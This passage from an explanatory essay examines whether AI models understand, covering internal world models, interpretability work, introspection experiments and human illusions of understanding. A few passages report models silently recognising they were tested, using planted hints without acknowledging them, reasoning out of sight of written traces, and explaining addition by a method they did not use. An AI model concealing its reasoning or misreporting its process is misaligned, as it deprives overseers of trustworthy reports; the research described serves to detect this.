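Such a rule doesn't exclude an internal model. Hundreds of them, each covering one kind of case, could together keep an accurate record of the board. They amount to an internal model if they feed into a shared record that the rest of the system relies on. In the Othello model, changing one disc in that record changed the predicted legal moves to match. The orbit model's five force laws show no sign of a shared record.

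A system made of partial rules should work wherever its rules overlap well and fail, sometimes badly, where they leave a gap. The shortest-route model fits this description. More training can fill gaps, so partial rules don't imply that progress will stop. But they make it harder to predict how a system will do on a new task from good results on familiar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also found that their Othello models tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same moves. They considered this a shortcoming because the models kept only as much of the board as they needed. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model but considered it useful. The intersections that model confused often allowed the same turns, so its next turn was still legal and it had time to recover.

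People use patchy models too. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tended to place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California, when it is to the west. They seemed to reason from the positions of the two states instead of consulting a single mental map. Around the same time, Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. The ball would go straight, but many students drew it continuing to curve, including some who had taken physics courses. We still credit these people with some understanding of geography and motion.

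The comparison has limits. Few taxi drivers would get lost because of one closed road, and a person who learns where Reno is can remember it. Still, if understanding requires a complete and consistent internal model, most people understand very little.

### Inside the leading models

In the studies of Othello, Manhattan and the solar system, the researchers knew the right answer beforehand, so they knew what to look for. They don't have that advantage with ordinary language, and nobody knows the right answer for everything a frontier model deals with.

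One way around this is to have another model interpret the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have captured much of what was in the vector. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. Because the training rewards only accurate rebuilding and doesn't explicitly require descriptions to be true, the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

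*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) describes a small set of internal patterns that a model can use to reason without writing anything down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that each pattern is linked to a word, and that the set formed during training without anyone designing it. When the researchers removed the set, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero, according to the Chinese news report *AI开始有意识了吗？* (Yicai, 2026).

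This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from changing the model, not just reading it. But removing patterns is less informative than the Othello edit, just as taking out a car's battery stops the car without showing what the battery does. The experiment indicates that silent reasoning depends on these patterns. It doesn't show how faithfully they represent what the model is reasoning about.

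Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, used to aim for a complete account of them. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team was now concentrating on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. The team also needs to investigate cases of unwanted behaviour. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going well enough for Anthropic to use it in monitoring, though not as the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A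 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the basic computing units of a network, even in models with trillions of weights. He thinks researchers misread the early examples of neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs. He calls this a working hypothesis, and it has some support from Shone and Dunlap (2026), who used single neurons to detect harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons generally beat a keyword search but usually did less well than detectors trained for the purpose. Even if Cammarata is right, researchers who know what each neuron responds to would still have much to learn about how billions of them produce a proof.

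For now, researchers can show that an AI system has and uses an internal model of some particular thing, but they can't show that it understands mathematics or medicine as a whole. Failing to find an internal model is also only weak evidence that none exists, as the first Othello probes showed.

### The limits of an open network

Inspection does address one of the philosophers' worries, Block's concern that two systems could give identical answers but produce them in different ways. It would reveal a list of conversations inside Block's conversation machine, whereas in the Othello model it reveals a representation of the board that the model keeps up to date.

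Even if Searle had every vector in the Othello model and knew which numbers stood for a black disc on E6, he would still say that the machine attaches no meaning to them. Experiments can show that a pattern in the model matches the board and that the model depends on that pattern, but whether this is enough for meaning is a philosophical question that more precise measurements won't answer.

It is even harder to tell from a model's internals whether it has the felt sense of understanding. Gurnee and colleagues compare the patterns they study to thoughts that people can report and reason with, but the comparison is based on what the patterns do, and they take no position on whether a model experiences anything. To infer experience from what the patterns do, researchers would have to know which kinds of processing are accompanied by feeling. They know little about this in people, and have learned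 it largely by asking them.

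## Is a feeling of understanding good evidence?

Researchers learn a lot about people's minds by asking them, so it is natural to ask a model whether it understands. Its answer is easy to confuse with a person's own sense of having understood, or with a user's impression that a machine understands. Suppose a model explains a theorem to a student, who comes away sure that both she and the model understand it. When she asks the model, it answers that it understands the theorem very well. Either of her beliefs could be wrong while the other is right, and the model might have given the same answer in both cases.

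### How well do people judge their own understanding?

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of who is most likely to overestimate their understanding, describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

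People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. General overconfidence can't fully explain it, because people overestimated themselves less on facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people partly confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who has used zippers for 30 years has good reason to feel familiar with them, and may realize only when writing the explanation that the question was about how the teeth and slider work.

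People may lower their ratings of their own understanding without having found a particular gap. According to *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings for unrelated things, so a difficult explanation may just make them more modest in general. Easy access to answers may raise their ratings instead. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may mistake what they can get from a search engine or an AI for what they already know.

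Sudden insight has a better record. In one common puzzle, people see three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and look for a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports that answers that came in a flash were right 63% of the time on average, compared with 38% for answers worked out step by step. Carola Salvi and colleagues had found the same advantage in four kinds of puzzle. According to *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles*, their explanation is that an insight reaches consciousness only when the unconscious work is complete, while someone reasoning step by step may run out of time and guess. If so, part of the gap comes from wrong guesses among the step-by-step answers.

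On another puzzle, which asks what three things have in common, insight answers were right 38% of the time, twice as often as worked-out answers (19%). Someone who trusted the feeling of insight would still have been wrong more often than not.

Experimenters can also induce the feeling artificially. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* describes experiments in which people saw words on one theme and then solved anagrams that looked like another word on that theme. Many had an "aha" moment at the wrong word, though false insights felt weaker than true ones. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) had people solve anagrams while reading claims such as "people's core qualities are fixed". People rated the claims as truer when they solved the anagram and felt an "aha". In a second experiment, this happened only if the claim and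 the insight came at the same moment. The participants seem to have attributed the feeling to the claim, even though solving an anagram is no evidence about human nature.

The philosopher J. D. Trout had already argued that such feelings mislead scientists too. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), he called the sense of understanding neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. He attributed it partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem predictable once people know it. A historian who knows that an empire fell can easily find causes that make its fall seem inevitable, and could have done the same for its survival if it had lasted.

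Stephen Grimm, a philosopher who later worked on the *Machine understanding* framework, argued in a 2009 essay that the feeling of understanding can be reliable. Roughly, he held that the feeling responds to how well a new idea fits with what a person already believes, so a good fit is a reasonable sign of truth if those beliefs are mostly accurate. An astronomer who believed that the planets circled the earth could feel that an explanation made perfect sense because it fit that false belief. The priming experiments match Grimm's account well, since the researchers produced false insights by giving people misleading background. But it is hard for people to tell whether their own beliefs are accurate enough, because accurate and inaccurate beliefs feel much the same to them.

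Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether understanding is something that happens in the mind. In his *Philosophical Investigations*, one person writes the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and then says, "Now I can go on!" The second person may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just thought "that's easy" and written 41. Any of these could happen in someone who understands the series, so none of them is essential. The formula could also occur to someone who has no idea how to use it. Wittgenstein concluded that understanding is closer to an ability than to an inner process. The person's training and the circumstances in which they speak are what justify saying "now I can go on."

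This fits the first of the three senses, functional understanding, and explains why testing is the obvious way to settle a doubt about one's own understanding. It also leaves room for studying the mechanism behind the ability, which Wittgenstein could accept without calling the mechanism "understanding". The feeling of understanding is a useful guide for an experienced person working on a problem with a definite answer, especially if they often find out whether they were right. It is a poor guide to whether someone could explain a mechanism they have never been asked to explain.

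### Why machines seem to understand

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because it talks as if it understood. It is named after ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. Vafa, who studied the taxi model's map of Manhattan, told the Harvard Gazette that when something talks and works like a person, people naturally assume it has a mental model of the world, as they do. That assumption is sensible with people, because someone who says "it's raining" has nearly always seen rain and would probably also know to take an umbrella. A program can produce the same sentence without having seen rain or knowing to take an umbrella.

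Two 2025 studies by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen give some idea of the size of the effect. Judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. They chose ELIZA, which Weizenbaum had written nearly 60 years earlier, 23% of the time. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character. The studies measured whether a program seems human, which isn't quite the same as seeming to understand.

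Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. A long, fluent explanation can therefore make a reader confident in a wrong answer, much as an "aha" moment can for a puzzle solver.

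A user's impression of what a model understands is better evidence when it comes from checking the model's work. For example, an engineer who has run several hundred of a model's programs and seen which ones failed has an impression based on a long series of tests.

### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Anthropic has asked whether Claude's step-by-step explanations describe the steps it took or are plausible arguments for an answer it had already reached. In 2025, its researchers traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. The model used one set of internal features to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit, rather than carrying digits as children learn to do at school. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit has to be 5, the answer can only be 95.

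When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This method works, but the researchers found no sign in their tracing that the model had used it. The model had learned to add by getting sums right and to explain addition from human explanations, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match the method it used.

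People also invent explanations for their choices. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and none mentioned position. Psychologists call this confabulation.

Models can also confabulate in their written reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. The small Claude model could add but failed to describe correctly what it did, which is a reason to ask whether models have any access to their own workings.

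### Injecting a thought

Introspection, in the strict sense, is access to one's own states that doesn't come from observing one's own behaviour. To test for it, researchers need to know the model's actual internal state so they can compare it with what the model reports. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) solved this by inserting a known state into the model.

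He recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, as it prepared to respond to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector that roughly stands for bread. In a separate conversation that never included the word "bread", he told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything and, if so, what.

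Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing an injected thought, named the right concept, and did so before the word had appeared in its own output. The last requirement matters because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection by reading its own text, as anyone else could. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no.

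Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The model is therefore at least six times as likely to say "yes" with an injection as without one, so a "yes" in this test is good evidence. A "no" is weak evidence. If half the trials contain an injection and the model answers "no" in 80% of those, a "no" raises the chance that nothing was injected from 50% to only about 56%. In one failed trial, the injected word was "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

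The result also depended on telling the model what to expect. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only two of the 50 answers with an injection referred to the injected concept. The model's reports were much less reliable under these conditions, which are closer to those in which an ordinary user might ask a model about itself.

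Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. That causal link must be internal to the model, and the model must also represent the fact that it has the state. A model that says "love" because researchers stimulated a pattern for love may not have noticed anything. Lindsey acknowledged that he had only indirect evidence for this last condition. The model also described its experiences vividly, once comparing an injected thought to a light coming on in a dark room, and he could not check whether such details were more than embellishment.

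### What are the models detecting?

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. The models often noticed an injection without being able to name it. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Giving Qwen the right word beforehand helped it name the concept much more than notice the injection. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then make up what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

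The researchers also asked Qwen about things that couldn't be true. At one of the settings where it detected injections best, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, so there was still a real effect, but some of its "yes" answers evidently meant very little.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for the circuit that detects injected thoughts in Gemma, an open Google model. Some internal features respond to the injected vector and suppress others that normally push the model to answer "no". Gemma lacked this ability after pretraining, when it claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not one had been injected. In another open model, the ability first appeared during training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training on good answers alone didn't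 produce it.

| Model | Reports an injected thought | Also names the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Not separated | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights (Lederman and Mahowald) | Up to 54% | Up to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights (Lederman and Mahowald) | Up to 32% | Up to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights, as released (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 11% | 5% | 0% |
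| The same, with its tendency to refuse removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

The last two rows suggest that ordinary training teaches models to deny having thoughts, including some they detect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found something similar in a smaller Qwen model, which denied an injection in words even though its inner layers showed clear signs of detecting it. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. A "no" from a model may therefore reflect its training or its prompt more than its internal state.

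Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models monitor themselves at all. In Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that left the activations alone but included a strange instruction in the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, both models failed to tell the two cases apart.

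They also point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside the network got too large. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, yet few people would say the rule was aware of anything. The experiments still support real detection, but only like that of a smoke alarm, which reliably responds to what is in the air but can't tell burnt toast from a house fire. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey had used, so Claude might do better on the three-way question.

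Later studies disagree. In September, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed models' hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and concluded that the models process information about those states and regulate whether to express it before they answer. In November, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) described models with an injected "pain" state. The state changed their behaviour, and researchers could still read it at the point where the answer forms. The models could learn to name it without error. Without that training, they reported it no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, so a state can evidently affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its self-reports.

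### Do models know what they know?

A model's report of its confidence is closer to "I understand this" than its report of an injected word is, and it is easier to check. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) asked ten fairly small open models, before they answered a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The correlation between their stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers then trained the models to predict their own accuracy, and the correlation rose to 0.73. Part of the improvement may come from reading the trained models' confidence directly from their activations instead of asking for a number.

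On questions similar to their training examples, the models had learned to match their confidence to their accuracy. On less similar questions, their confidence matched how consistently they gave the same answer. Accuracy and consistency usually go together, since a model that has learned the capital of France will answer "Paris" every time. But a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will also answer "Sydney" every time, with confidence. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, in that familiarity with an answer can be mistaken for knowledge.

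Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question, then had them try. Once the researchers allowed for how good each model was overall, differences in confidence barely helped predict which model would get a question right. If Claude said it could answer a question and Gemini said it couldn't, for example, that was little reason to expect Claude to do better on it. The models shared a rough idea of which questions were hard, and Claude's confidence predicted Gemini's performance about as well as its own.

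Mathematics appeared to be an exception, because models trained to reason tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could, as the researchers found when they read the reasoning. Their answers are therefore not evidence of direct self-knowledge. Still, trying is a sensible way to find out, and a person unsure whether they understand zippers could usefully do the same.

Other studies suggest that models have some knowledge of themselves, though the results are mixed. In a study by Felix Binder and colleagues, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had information the second lacked. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports no such advantage for grammar. When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched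 other models' internal probabilities about as well as their own. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), reports that GPT-5 can describe how it makes decisions roughly as well as people can, which GPT-4o could not, but that leading models still express their uncertainty poorly. Most of these results come from models older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, so the negative ones may not hold for newer models.

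### When would a model's report count?

People often write "I finally see why this works" after solving a problem, so a model trained on their text learns to write it too, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to seeing why. Later training that rewards a friendly or modest tone can make the phrase more or less frequent. The phrase therefore reflects the training data and the developer's preferences, and is very weak evidence of whether the model has grasped the problem.

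In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) compare two reports that models give about themselves. In the first, a model describes the process behind its own "creative" writing, and they don't accept this as introspection. In the second, a model correctly infers its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. They call this a minimal example of introspection, though presumably one without conscious experience. Lindsey prefers a stricter definition, because a model could infer its temperature by reading its own output, as another reader could.

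*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes controls for a stricter test. Researchers alter one known thing inside a model and ask the model what changed. They also run sham trials in which nothing changes, and others in which a different alteration disrupts the output just as much. A report counts only if it contains information about the alteration that the prompt, the visible answer and general disruption can't explain. A model that always claims to notice something will fail the sham trials, even if its reports sound convincing.

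In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) examine how a model produces a report about itself. They trained models to decide according to certain preferences, but not to describe those preferences. With enough training, some models began to describe them accurately. In these models, the parts of the network that mattered for deciding were also more likely to matter for reporting. By contrast, when Claude explained its addition, the explanation apparently had little to do with the features that had produced the sum. Comparing the processes behind an answer and its explanation could help researchers spot a confabulation even when they don't know the right answer, though so far the method has worked only in a restricted setting.

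A claim to understand is harder to test than a claim to have noticed bread, because nobody has found a vector for understanding. But a researcher could find a model's internal record of some subject, as others did with the Othello board, and damage it slightly. The researcher could then ask the model how well it understands the subject, before it attempts any problems. If the model reported understanding the subject less well after this damage, but not after equal damage elsewhere, its report would be good evidence about the record.

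### "I feel that I understand, and it doesn't"

Some people argue from their own experience that machines lack understanding. They know what it feels like when something makes sense, believe that machines have no such feeling, and conclude that machines don't understand. Searle's Chinese Room argument is persuasive partly because he appeals to this feeling when he compares reading English with shuffling Chinese symbols.

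The second step is plausible, but asking the model can't establish it. Training also affects how likely a model is to output "I have no feelings," and the injection studies found outputs that denied internal events the model had registered. Anyone who dismisses a model's claim to feel insight as imitation should be equally wary of its denial.

Even if a machine has no feeling of understanding, it may still understand. In people, the feeling can be a fairly good sign of understanding without being necessary for it, just as a fever is a sign of illness but a patient can be ill without one. Puzzle solvers who worked out their answers step by step, without any flash of insight, were right more than a third of the time.

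The argument works if the feeling is part of what "understanding" means, and some philosophers think something like it is. Chen and colleagues treat felt experience as a requirement that one can add to an account based on abilities or internal models. They give the example of someone who knows the sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the earth and then sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The comparison may give the person a deeper understanding than the number did, or a different kind that a system without consciousness couldn't have. But part of what the person gains is an ability, such as picking something of the right size to stand for Jupiter. A system that suggests a chestnut has that ability too, whether or not it pictures anything.
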